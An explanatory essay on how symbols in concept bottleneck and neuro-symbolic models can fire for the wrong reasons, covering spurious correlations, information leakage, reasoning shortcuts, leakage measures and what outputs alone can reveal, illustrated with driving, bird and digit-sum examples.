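# Symbols that fire for the wrong reasons in explainable models, and whether outputs alone can reveal them

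## What does it mean for a symbol to fire for the wrong reason?

Some machine-learning models explain each decision by showing the human-readable properties they computed along the way. A bird classifier might show "grey legs" and "curved beak" next to the species name, and a driving model might show "red light" next to the command to stop. Researchers call these properties symbols or concepts. A symbol fires when the model marks it as present or gives it a high score. Such models are useful because a person can inspect the reasons for a decision and correct the wrong ones, but this only works if each symbol responds to the thing its name refers to.

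A driving model might take an image from a dashboard camera and decide whether the car may proceed. Given an image with a pedestrian and no traffic light, the model correctly stops the car but displays "red light" as the reason. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) builds much of its introduction to the subject around this case, which simplifies a real driving dataset, BDD-OIA. A model with this fault can make the correct decision on every image in training and testing and still give a false reason whenever someone crosses the road.

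### The detector and the head

These models have two parts. The detector, g, takes the input x and returns a list of concept scores, usually between 0 and 1. The head, f, takes those scores and returns a label, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) use this notation in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and their bird classifier is a typical example. Its detector is a large image network that scores 112 concepts. Its head is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the scores for each of 200 species, using learned weights. The head never receives the image, so the image can affect the label only through the scores.

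The driving model works the same way with fewer concepts. In one of Marconato and colleagues' examples, the detector gives an image a score of 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". The head contains a rule: the car stops exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. One common type of head treats the scores as independent probabilities and adds up the probability of every combination of concepts that requires a stop. Here that comes to

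P(stop | x) = 1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.2) = 0.92,

so the car stops. The green-light score drops out because the rule does not mention green lights.

The two main families of these models differ in where the head comes from. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, training fits the head to data. In a neuro-symbolic model, people write the rules in advance (traffic law, say, or arithmetic) and training fits only the detector. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, describe both families in one framework, in which supplying the rules amounts to fixing the head in advance. They also point out that some neuro-symbolic models learn their rules, so the boundary between the families isn't strict.

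The families usually also differ in their training data. A standard CBM trains on images for which people have marked the concepts as present or absent. Neuro-symbolic models normally train on labels alone, because marking every concept in every image is expensive. Only the rule then connects the symbol "red light" to red lights, and the rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike. A CBM has a different weakness. Its head adapts to whatever the detector's scores track, so a mistake in the detector may not produce a wrong label.

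### Three failures that look alike

Papers on explainable models use "spurious", "leakage" and "shortcut", not always consistently, for several ways a symbol can fire for the wrong reason. Three of these ways are worth distinguishing because they have different causes and because a test that detects one can miss another.

A symbol can respond to a cue that merely accompanies the thing it names. In an example from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, wings always appear against a blue background, so a detector may learn to use the background as evidence for "wings" even if every concept label in the training set is right. *Probing the Probes* (2025) defines a feature as spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. The paper finds that classifiers that detect a concept from a network's hidden activations often reach high accuracy while relying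 heavily on such features. A high detection score on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence that the detector responds to the right thing.

Final labels have the same problem. *UNBOX* (2026), a method for auditing image classifiers from the outside, found that a standard network often assigned the label "snorkel" because of water, waves or marine animals. In a CBM, a concept detector can use the whole animal as its cue. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) studied CUB, the standard benchmark for CBMs, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Beak shape correlates with species, so a detector can score "curved beak" from anything that identifies the species. Model design may be part of the cause. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) links such errors to models that predict many local concepts, such as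 the properties of individual body parts, from one feature vector for the entire image.

Information leakage is a different fault, in which the score carries information about the label, or about other concepts, beyond what the true value of the concept would carry. Suppose a "grey legs" score is above 0.5 exactly when the legs are grey, so it is perfect as a yes-or-no symbol, but it is always 0.93 for one grey-legged species and 0.97 for another. The head can then learn to separate the two species by that difference, while a reader sees "grey legs" in both explanations and learns nothing about why the labels differ. Training the detector and the head together makes leakage more likely.

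The driving model need not have either of these problems. Its "red light" symbol may respond to pedestrians themselves and to nothing in the background, and it may be a plain yes or no with no hidden decimals. The error is in the assignment of meanings to names. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, describe how the meanings can merge, so that pedestrians and red lights both make "red light" fire, or both make "pedestrian" fire. The two meanings can also be swapped. In each case "green light" stays correct and the car stops when it should. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still yields correct labels under the model's rules. Swaps can occur even in very simple tasks. A programmer who wants a model to add two handwritten digits might set aside ten symbols for the left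 digit and ten for the right, and the trained model might use them the other way round and still get the same sum.

More data helps when a symbol relies on a correlated cue, but it may not help with a reasoning shortcut. Photographs of wings against trees and brick walls would break the link between "wings" and blue. Photographs of every possible combination of pedestrians and lights would not correct the driving model, because its faulty assignment gives the right label on all of them. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction between ordinary shortcuts and reasoning shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

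They also tested a neuro-symbolic model on real driving scenes from BDD-OIA, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Trained on labels alone, it had an F1 score of 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms; 100 is perfect.) Adding concept annotations to the training data raised the concept score to 60.5 and slightly lowered the action score, to 68.2. Real street scenes are hard, and even a detector trained purely on the annotations reached only 60.3, so shortcuts don't explain all of the shortfall from 100. The gain of about 21 points from adding annotations is a better guide to how much the labels left undetermined. For some actions, the label-trained model reported the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was.

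Real models can have more than one of these faults at once. A "curved beak" score that tracks the species responds to a correlated cue and also gives the head more information about the species than the beak alone would. The distinction still matters because the same test can catch one fault and miss another. Comparing yes-or-no symbols with the truth would expose the merged "red light" on the first image of a pedestrian. It would miss the leaking "grey legs" score, and it would miss the blue background for as long as wings and blue sky kept appearing together.

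### Faithful to the head, false about the street

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision, whether or not it sounds convincing. A faithful explanation can still be false, as the driving model shows.

On the image with the pedestrian, the detector returns "red light" = 1, "pedestrian" = 0 and "green light" = 0. The head applies its rule and stops the car. If someone sets "red light" to 0 and leaves the other scores alone, the head's output changes to "go". The head relied only on that symbol, so an explanation that cites "red light" accurately describes the step from concepts to label. The error occurs earlier, when the detector maps the image to symbols. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues call the resulting explanation misleading and note that it does not reflect the input at all. A reader who takes "red light" to mean a red light will wrongly believe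 there is one on the street.

The same experiment shows how a user's correction can make the model behave worse. A supervisor who sees "red light" active for an image without a traffic light would reasonably switch the symbol off. Unless the supervisor also notices that "pedestrian" should be on, the corrected model drives at the pedestrian. Saralajew and colleagues make a similar argument for CBMs. The head learns from the detector's own scores, so if the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the head learns to use it as evidence of the species. A person who corrects the score by looking at the beak gives the head a value with a different meaning from the one it was trained on. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections directly, but the argument follows from how the head learns.

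An explanation can also be unfaithful to the head, because some variants of the CBM let information bypass the displayed scores. In a concept embedding model, the detector represents each concept by a hidden vector, and the head works from those vectors. Saralajew and colleagues trained one on per-image annotations of the CUB birds, and it named the right species 67.5% of the time. A linear classifier given only the displayed scores was right 52.2% of the time. The same kind of classifier matched the full model when given the hidden vectors, which suggests that the missing information was in the vectors and that the classifier was not just too weak to use the scores. An explanation from such a model can name every symbol correctly and still leave out part of what produced the decision. A model can also be faithful without naming its symbols correctly.

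Reasoning shortcuts matter little to someone who only wants the label, since they leave the labels' accuracy and compliance with the rules intact, according to Marconato and colleagues' overview. They cause harm when people read the symbols or reuse them. In one of the overview's examples, an engineer pairs the faulty detector with new rules for an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency. The detector classifies pedestrians as red lights, so the ambulance does not stop for them.

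### What an observer may have

Whether someone can discover these faults depends on their access to the model. A customer of a remote service may see only a label, while the developer can inspect the model's internals and retrain it. The table lists six levels of access, roughly from least to most.

| What the observer has | A check it allows | Outputs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on given inputs | Measure how often the label is right | Yes |
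| Labels plus displayed symbols | See whether symbols and label fit together under the rules | Yes |
| Answers to inputs of the observer's choosing | Blur a bird's beak and see whether "curved beak" falls | Yes |
| Annotated concepts | Compare reported symbols with the true ones | No |
| Retrained copies, or a detector and head that come apart | Connect one copy's detector to another copy's head | No |
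| Internals: weights, hidden activations, training code | Look for species information in the hidden vectors | No |

The first three rows count as "outputs alone". Labels alone cannot distinguish a sound driving model from one that confuses pedestrians with red lights, because both give the same labels. Displaying the symbols gives an observer more information, but their confidence scores may not show which symbols to doubt. *BEARS*, by Marconato and colleagues, found that leading neuro-symbolic models were highly confident about the concepts they had confused. An observer who chooses the inputs can learn more by separating things that normally occur together.

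A CBM's concept scores count as outputs even though they come from the middle of the model. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, note that CBMs natively output concept predictions. For an ordinary neural network, they had to extract concepts from its hidden activations with a separate technique. Checking whether "red light" fires on pedestrians can therefore require only outputs for one model but internals for another. It also depends on what the operator chooses to show. If a service runs a CBM but returns only the label, its customers have only the access described in the first row.

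The levels are not strictly nested. Someone may have a large set of annotated images but no way to submit new ones, or two retrained copies of a model but no annotations. Unlike everything else in the table, annotations describe only the inputs, not the model. A person who looks at the photograph, sees a pedestrian and no traffic light, and rejects "red light" as the reason has in effect annotated one image. This is easy for red lights but much harder for the leg colour of a bird half hidden by leaves, and looking at images one by one is impractical for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

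## How does training put the wrong information into a symbol?

A detector learns whatever lowers its training loss, and that loss depends only partly on what the symbols' names mean. Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a CBM. In sequential training, the detector first learns to reproduce people's concept annotations, and the head then learns from the frozen detector's scores. In joint training, the detector and the head learn together, so errors in the final label can change the detector. In independent training, the head learns from the annotated concept values and receives the detector's scores only once the model is in use.

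Joint training minimises a single loss, which Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write in this form:

L = L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_c(g(x), c)

Here y is the correct label and c is the list of annotated concept values. The label loss L_y grows as the predicted label gets worse, and the concept loss L_c grows as the scores move away from the annotations. The developer chooses λ, the weight on the concept loss. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary neural network with concept names attached to one of its layers.

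### How the label reshapes a score

Each training step begins with the model computing its concept scores and a label for some images. The training algorithm then works out how the loss would change if each score were slightly higher, and adjusts the detector's weights to move the score in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single score ĉ, this slope has two parts:

∂L/∂ĉ = ∂L_y/∂ĉ + λ ∂L_c/∂ĉ

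The first part pulls the score towards whatever value helps the head predict the right label, regardless of what the concept means. The second part pulls the score towards its annotated value. If λ is small, the first part dominates.

The "grey legs" score from the previous section, 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for another, shows how this exchange can lower the total loss. If the two species share every concept on the list, the true concepts cannot separate them. The head can then do no better than give each species a probability of 50%, which produces a cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) of 0.69 per image. Lowering the score from 0.97 to 0.93 for one species raises the average concept loss by about 0.02. But a head that draws its dividing line at 0.95 and puts a weight of 50 on the score can now give the correct species a probability of 73%, which reduces the label loss by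 0.38. At λ = 1, the total loss falls by about 0.36.

The exchange remains worthwhile until λ reaches about 18. But a head with twice the weight needs only half the gap between the scores, which roughly doubles this break-even value. Raising λ therefore narrows the gap but may not close it.

Parisini and colleagues observed this effect in a small artificial task with two concepts, where the label was positive if either concept was present, as in the rule for stopping the car. With λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the label and with the second concept. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's. On larger datasets, leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, the models often learned the label poorly or leaked more.

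In the same experiments, leakage also increased when the list of concepts was incomplete (in 14 of 15 comparisons) and when the head was too simple for the task (in 7 of 9). If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a weighted sum cannot express, training tends to push that combination into the scores. Strong concept supervision generally did not make up for a head of the wrong form.

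### More room than a yes or no needs

This kind of leakage needs scores with decimals, because a yes-or-no symbol has only two possible values, while a score rounded to two decimals has 101. Even if two such scores must both stay on the correct side of 0.5, they have about 2,500 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 200 species in CUB its own code. Some models pass logits to the head, the unbounded numbers a detector computes before converting them to probabilities. Logits can carry even more information, and Parisini and colleagues found that logit models leaked more than probability models even at the best setting of λ.

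A frozen detector still outputs decimal scores, which can leak information. Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in jointly trained CBMs in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), and Mahinpei and colleagues extended the finding to soft scores in general, including those of sequentially trained models, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). A sequential detector never receives a signal from the label, but its confidence can still vary by species. For example, legs are easier to see on a wading bird than on one that perches among leaves. The head trains on those scores and can learn to use the difference.

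Researchers disagree about whether rounding every score to 0 or 1 fully prevents leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that a "hard" CBM, which they define as one that rounds its scores and trains its head independently, cannot leak. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues for the finding that hard concepts leak too, though less. Part of the disagreement may come from how the head is trained. A rounded symbol can still be wrong, and its errors can follow the label. For example, a "curved beak" detector that really tracks the species will tend to make the same mistake on every bird of a given species. A head can learn to exploit these mistakes if it trains on the rounded symbols, but not if it trains on the true concept values.

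### What concept annotations leave undetermined

Even if a developer annotates every image and gives the label no influence over the detector, the concept loss measures only how well the score matches the annotation on the training images. If two concepts always occur together in those images, a detector for either one will match the annotations equally well.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested this with computer-generated images of six 3D shapes. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) appeared only together. The researchers tested the detector on images in which the shapes varied independently. It was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Apparently it had learned to recognise the ring and used the ring as the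 sign of both shapes. Its accuracy on ordinary spheres also fell, to 82.3%, although spheres were not part of the correlated pair.

With the full training set, accuracy on the icosphere dropped only when the correlation reached about 0.9, though weaker correlations were enough with less training data. Real datasets do contain strong correlations. In CUB, a yellow belly usually comes with a yellow breast, and 119 of the 5,095 concept pairs that Heidemann and colleagues compared had a correlation above 0.6. For such pairs, the detector was less accurate on images with only one of the two concepts than on images with both or neither. This comparison requires concept annotations but no new images, although the most strongly correlated pairs may have few or no images with just one of the concepts. After the researchers erased a bird's bill from one photograph, the detector still predicted properties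 of the bill. A later section covers this kind of test.

A fixed background, such as the blue behind the wings in the earlier example, causes the same problem and is harder to address because it usually has no name on the concept list. Some methods try to weaken the connection between a concept and its background by showing the detector the concept without its surroundings. For example, VLG-CBM, one of the systems examined in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), can add cut-outs of the relevant image region to its training set.

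The annotations may also be wrong. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on CBMs. Six of the ten datasets those papers used most had annotator errors or uncertainty. CUB, which 72 of the papers used, also has missing values, such as body parts marked "not visible", and concepts on which annotators can reasonably disagree. More supervision does not help if the errors correlate with the class label. For example, an annotator who recognises a bird's species might fill in its beak shape from memory, and a detector that fits such annotations well will learn to infer beak shape from the species in a similar way.

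Expert annotation is expensive, so many developers now get concept labels from foundation models, which are large models already trained on broad data. Debole and colleagues compared labels from three of these models with human annotations. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, Grounding DINO locates objects that a text describes, and LLaVA answers questions about images. On CUB, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO marked as present were present, and it found 90% of all the concepts that were present. On Shapes3d, a set of simple rendered objects, CLIP scored only about 30% on both measures, although the paper rates it the best of the three there. The models must have encountered plenty of colours and shapes in training, so the researchers suspect that the synthetic images were too unlike the training data. Without expert annotations, a developer could not easily tell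 whether a model's labels were as accurate as those on CUB or as poor as those on Shapes3d.

### Measuring leakage with annotations

Concept accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of yes-or-no symbols that match the annotations. It catches the faulty icosphere but misses information carried in the decimals of the detectors' scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on 3dshapes, another set of rendered shapes, with λ at 0.1 and 0.01. Both models had perfect concept and label accuracy. The researchers then replaced the detectors' scores with the true concept values. The first model's head did as well as a head trained on true concepts from the start, but the second model's head did 67 percentage points worse, because it had come to depend on information that the true values did not contain.

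Information theory offers a more direct measure. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and the mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Parisini and colleagues define the concepts-task leakage of concept i as

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ_i is the model's score and c_i is the true value. A positive result means that the score tells more about the label than the concept itself does. Interconcept leakage makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts. It takes the mutual information between two learned scores, subtracts the mutual information between the two true concepts, and counts any excess as leakage. (Each term is first divided by the square root of the product of the two entropies.) A "wings" score that also depends on "beak" would raise this second measure.

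Makonnen and colleagues use a different quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the scores together add about the label once every true concept is known. The two approaches can disagree. The table gives three invented worked examples. In the first two, pedestrians and red lights each appear independently in half of the images, and the car must stop for either. The third contains equal numbers of two grey-legged species that share all their listed concepts.

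| Fault | Accuracy of the symbol | CTL of the symbol | I(y; ĉ \| c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red light" fires for red lights and pedestrians alike | 75% | 0.62 | 0 |
| "Red light" and "pedestrian" have swapped meanings | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| "Grey legs" is 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for the other | 100% | 1 | 1 bit |

The merged "red light" scores high on CTL because it fires exactly when the car should stop, so it reveals more about the label than a real red light does. The conditional measure is zero because the pedestrians and the lights together determine the label. Neither measure detects the swap, since each symbol carries as much information as it should, but about the wrong thing. Concept accuracy detects the swap but not the grey legs, so a developer with annotations should use it alongside a leakage measure.

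Estimating these quantities from finite data is difficult. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores, then compare their losses. On artificial data, the estimates mostly fell as expected when the researchers reduced the leakage. However, some were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information, and the results depended on the type of classifier. Parisini and colleagues checked their own measure, CTL, against the drop in accuracy when true concepts replace the scores. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets and was 0.72 on CUB. CTL is therefore a useful but far from perfect guide to which models will respond badly to correction.

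Debole and colleagues proposed a third measure, LEAK. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. Using only the first ℓ concepts, they train one linear classifier to predict the label from the true values and another to predict it from the model's scores. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's. With few and nearly irrelevant concepts, both classifiers should do badly, so a large gap suggests that the scores contain information they shouldn't. Repeating this for every ℓ up to the total number of concepts, k, gives

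LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0),

where Z is a constant that puts the maximum at 1.

The table compares a CBM that learned from expert annotations with two that learned from foundation models. LF-CBM (label-free CBM) uses similarity scores from CLIP, and VLG-CBM uses labels from Grounding DINO. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to predict the person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes. Concept AUC measures how well a score ranks images that have the concept above images that lack it.

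| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3d | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| CUB | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Random guessing should give an AUC of 0.5, so averages as low as 0.25 are odd, and these figures are safer for comparing models than as absolute measures. On all three datasets, LF-CBM or VLG-CBM predicted labels nearly as well as the expert-trained CBM, or better, with symbols that matched their names far less well. Expert annotation did not eliminate leakage, as the 0.41 on CelebA shows.

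LF-CBM's result on CUB exposes a weakness in LEAK. LF-CBM had the least accurate symbols in the table, but its leakage was almost zero. LEAK counts only information about the label beyond what the true concepts provide. In CUB the true concepts provide nearly all the information about the label, since a head given all the true values in Parisini and colleagues' experiments identified every species correctly. A model can therefore attach the wrong meanings to its symbols and still show little leakage. Debole and colleagues also note that a linear classifier can miss information that a score encodes in a more complicated form.

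### Good labels from meaningless symbols

A model can label images correctly even when its concepts have nothing to do with them. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters in one test and with terms from Roman law in another. Models of a common type still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

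In these models, a pretrained network f turns the image x into a list of numbers, f(x). A matrix W_c turns those numbers into concept scores, and a second matrix, the head W_f, turns the scores into a label. The result is W_f W_c f(x), and the product of two matrices is just another matrix. If the list of concepts is long enough, the head can undo W_c and classify the image as if the concepts weren't there. LF-CBM has this structure. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step between the image features and the concepts so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. That makes label accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but it cannot guarantee that each symbol responds to the concept it names, since the early CBMs had non-linear detectors and still leaked.

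To show that a model depends on such hidden information, Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark of cartoon robots, in which a known rule assigns each robot to one of two types by its body parts. A CBM with the right concepts and correct annotations improved from 84.5% to 92.0% when the researchers corrected its symbols. A label-free CBM that learned from CLIP's annotations started at 71.9% and fell to 53.6% after the same kind of correction.

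CLIP's mistakes could explain this without any leakage, because the head might have adapted to the wrong values during training. The researchers therefore replaced each score with the model's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. No symbol changed from yes to no, yet accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the head must have relied on the decimals. Unlike the measures above, this check needs no concept annotations. It does require labelled images and a way to set the scores the head receives, so a customer who can view the symbols but not change them could not run it.

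### Models that go around their symbols

Leakage measures compare scores with true concepts, so they work only if the decision depends on the scores. In a concept embedding model, the decision depends on hidden vectors instead. When Parisini and colleagues increased the concept supervision of such models, leakage in the displayed scores fell, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts. Anyone measuring only the displayed scores would have concluded that the model was improving. On CUB, these models classify species about as well after developers remove up to 90% of the annotated concepts, which suggests that their success depends little on the concepts.

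The energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM), as Skirzyński and colleagues describe it, computes one encoding of the image and uses it both to detect the concepts and, until someone corrects a concept, to predict the label. Even if its displayed scores matched the true concepts perfectly and a leakage measure found no leakage, the label would still come from the image encoding. On the robots with CLIP's annotations, the ECBM's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 66.2% once the researchers corrected at most one concept per robot, which makes the model predict from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore meaningful only if we know that the head has no other source of information, and the displayed symbols alone do not establish that.

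### The dispute over whether leakage is harmful

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect. Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the image contains hints of spread, joint training can store them in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who reads the grade won't know that the recommendation depends on spread, and correcting the grade may alter the recommendation for reasons unrelated to tumour grade. If the list of concepts is incomplete and no further annotations are available, Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model for the task.

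*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. It argues that concept lists are almost always incomplete in practice and that a model limited to the listed concepts will be too inaccurate for anyone to want, so some information must reach the head by another route. The paper calls this "benign leakage" if it meets two conditions. First, the additional information R must cover what the concepts leave out, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the image, C the true concepts and Y the label. Second, the information about each named concept must stay in its own component, so that a user can change that component without disturbing the rest.

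Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss: the label loss computed with every concept set to its true value. This pushes the head to use correct concepts properly while drawing on the additional information for everything else. In the main demonstration, which uses CUB with only 22 concepts, a "hybrid" CBM also received 500 unnamed activations that could carry any information. With the new loss term, it classified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the independent model's, and it improved when users corrected them. For each species, the five concepts with the largest weights in each model had an average of 4.3 in common, compared with 4.5 for two independent models with different random starting points.

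These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct, though Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that it sometimes does. Several leaky models in the same experiments did not respond to corrections until the new term was added to their training. The evidence that explanations remain informative is weaker, because the overlap concerns only the largest weights, and 500 unnamed activations with small weights can together outweigh five concepts. The gain in accuracy also indicates how much the symbols leave out. On at least a quarter of the test images, the hybrid was right and the independent model was wrong, and most of that advantage presumably came from activations that no user could read.

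Espinosa Zarlenga replies that without leakage, a model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. I think this conflates two kinds of incompleteness. A model that rounds its symbols and uses nothing else may often be wrong, but its symbols account for everything the head did, whereas the hybrid is right more often and its symbols account for less. A user who mainly wants to improve the label by supplying corrections may do better with the hybrid. An auditor who wants to know why the model chose that label would do better with the first model, at least if its symbols fire for the right reasons.

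The robots also suggest a limit to what leakage can supply. In one version of the task, the concept list covered six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had one of four other types. A concept embedding model still stored the foot shape of these robots, and a classifier trained on their vectors could recover it 99% of the time. Yet even with every concept corrected, the model reached only 87.6%, slightly below the 88% of a plain neural network without concepts. Its vectors contained the missing information, but in a form that a head fitted to six types of foot could hardly use for the other four.

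## Can a model give every correct answer with the wrong symbols?

A model can answer correctly with the wrong symbols even if nothing leaks, as the swap of "red light" and "pedestrian" showed. Reasoning shortcuts of this kind mainly affect neuro-symbolic models that train on labels alone. How much we can learn about the symbols from the labels depends on the rules, and for small tasks we can calculate it exactly.

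### What the labels determine

Write g* for an ideal detector, which returns the true concept values of every input, and f for the rules. The correct label is then f(g*(x)), and the trained model's label is f(g(x)). Training searches for the detector g that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood, meaning the highest probability under the model. The average log-likelihood equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's label probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they agree. Marconato and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, therefore state that a model reaches maximum likelihood exactly when

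f(g(x)) = f(g*(x))

for every input x that can occur in the data.

This condition can hold even when g(x) differs from g*(x). If the rules give two concept vectors (combinations of concept values) the same label, a detector can report one wherever the other is true without changing the likelihood. The concepts are then non-identifiable, meaning that even infinitely many labelled images could not determine them.

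Let α be the map that takes each true concept vector c to the vector the model reports for it. The intended map leaves every vector unchanged. Any other map is a reasoning shortcut if f(α(c)) = f(c) for every c in the training data.

The likelihood result assumes that the image affects the label only through the listed concepts, and that the model has the same rules that produced the labels. Counting shortcuts also requires each image to have one definite concept vector and each vector to give one definite label. The basic theory further assumes that the detector can represent any function and has unlimited data. Real tasks have noisy labels, half-hidden traffic lights and incomplete concept lists, none of which should make the true concepts easier to recover. A more restricted detector, however, may have fewer ways to learn the wrong concepts.

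The theorem shows that shortcuts are possible, but a network might still learn the intended concepts. According to the overview, models have learned shortcuts on many standard benchmarks, often collapsing the true combinations into a few reported ones. Switching to another neuro-symbolic architecture doesn't remove the problem. The main architectures treat uncertain concepts differently, but they all apply the same rules to definite ones, so they share the shortcuts defined here.

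### Sixty ways to read two sums

Suppose a model must learn to read handwritten digits from sums alone. Its training set has only two examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The same detector reads each image separately. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the detector reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The model gets both sums right even though it misreads all four digits.

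The values for 4 and 5 must add up to 9, which leaves ten possibilities, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. The values for 3 and 2 must add up to 5, which leaves six. Neither choice restricts the other, so 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the training set, and only one is intended.

Adding two examples to the training set, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, removes the other 59. The first means the detector must read 5 as 5. Then 4 + 5 = 9 fixes the value of 4, 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 fixes 2. If the training set contains every pair of digits, the equal pairs alone are enough to determine every digit, because a detector that gives both images of a digit d the same value can produce the sum 2d only if that value is d.

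This argument depends on the shared detector. If one network takes both images as input, it can mislabel the digits differently for each pair. For example, nine pairs of digits add up to 10, and the network can output any of those nine pairs for each one, which gives 9⁹ (about 387 million) possibilities for that sum alone. Over all 100 pairs, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ mappings from true pairs to output pairs get every sum right.

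Real models rarely reach zero label error, so it matters how quickly the symbols improve as the labels do. The overview reports a bound by Wang and colleagues (2023) for a detector shared across k images. The bound applies if k copies of one value never give the same label as k copies of another. This condition guarantees a wrong label only when the model misreads all k images in the same way, which is much rarer than misreading one. The concept error can therefore reach roughly the k-th root of the label error. For pairs of digits, and ignoring constants, the bound allows a concept error of about 10% when the label error is 1%.

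### Twenty-seven ways to stop

The driving rule has more serious ambiguities, which more examples cannot remove. The table shows the correct action for an ordinary car and for an ambulance in an emergency, under each of the four combinations of pedestrians and red lights.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Go | Go |
| No | Yes | Stop | Go |
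| Yes | No | Stop | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop |

For the ordinary car, only a clear road gives "go", so the model must represent a clear road correctly. The other three combinations all give "stop", so the model can represent each one as any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that preserve every label. One is intended, and the other 26 include the swap and the maps where one symbol fires for both pedestrians and red lights.

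Someone who submitted a million images and checked only whether the car stopped would get the same answers from all 27 models. Adding "green light", a concept the rule ignores, to the concept list raises the number of maps to 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624.

Separate detectors would, in principle, help here too. If the "pedestrian" detector received only the people in an image and the "red light" detector only the traffic lights, only the intended map would remain possible. On a clear road, both symbols must be off. When a red light appears, the pedestrian detector's input doesn't change, so "red light" must turn on for the car to stop. But someone must first separate the people from the traffic lights in every image, which supplies much of the information that the labels lack. Marconato and colleagues note that hand-drawn boxes around objects are seldom available and that automatic object detectors introduce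 their own errors.

Changing the rule can expose the fault, as with the ambulance that did not stop for pedestrians because its detector classified them as red lights. If a switch in the cab, rather than the camera, signals the emergency to the model, a single labelled emergency scene with a pedestrian and no traffic light is enough to reveal the error, because the correct label is still "stop".

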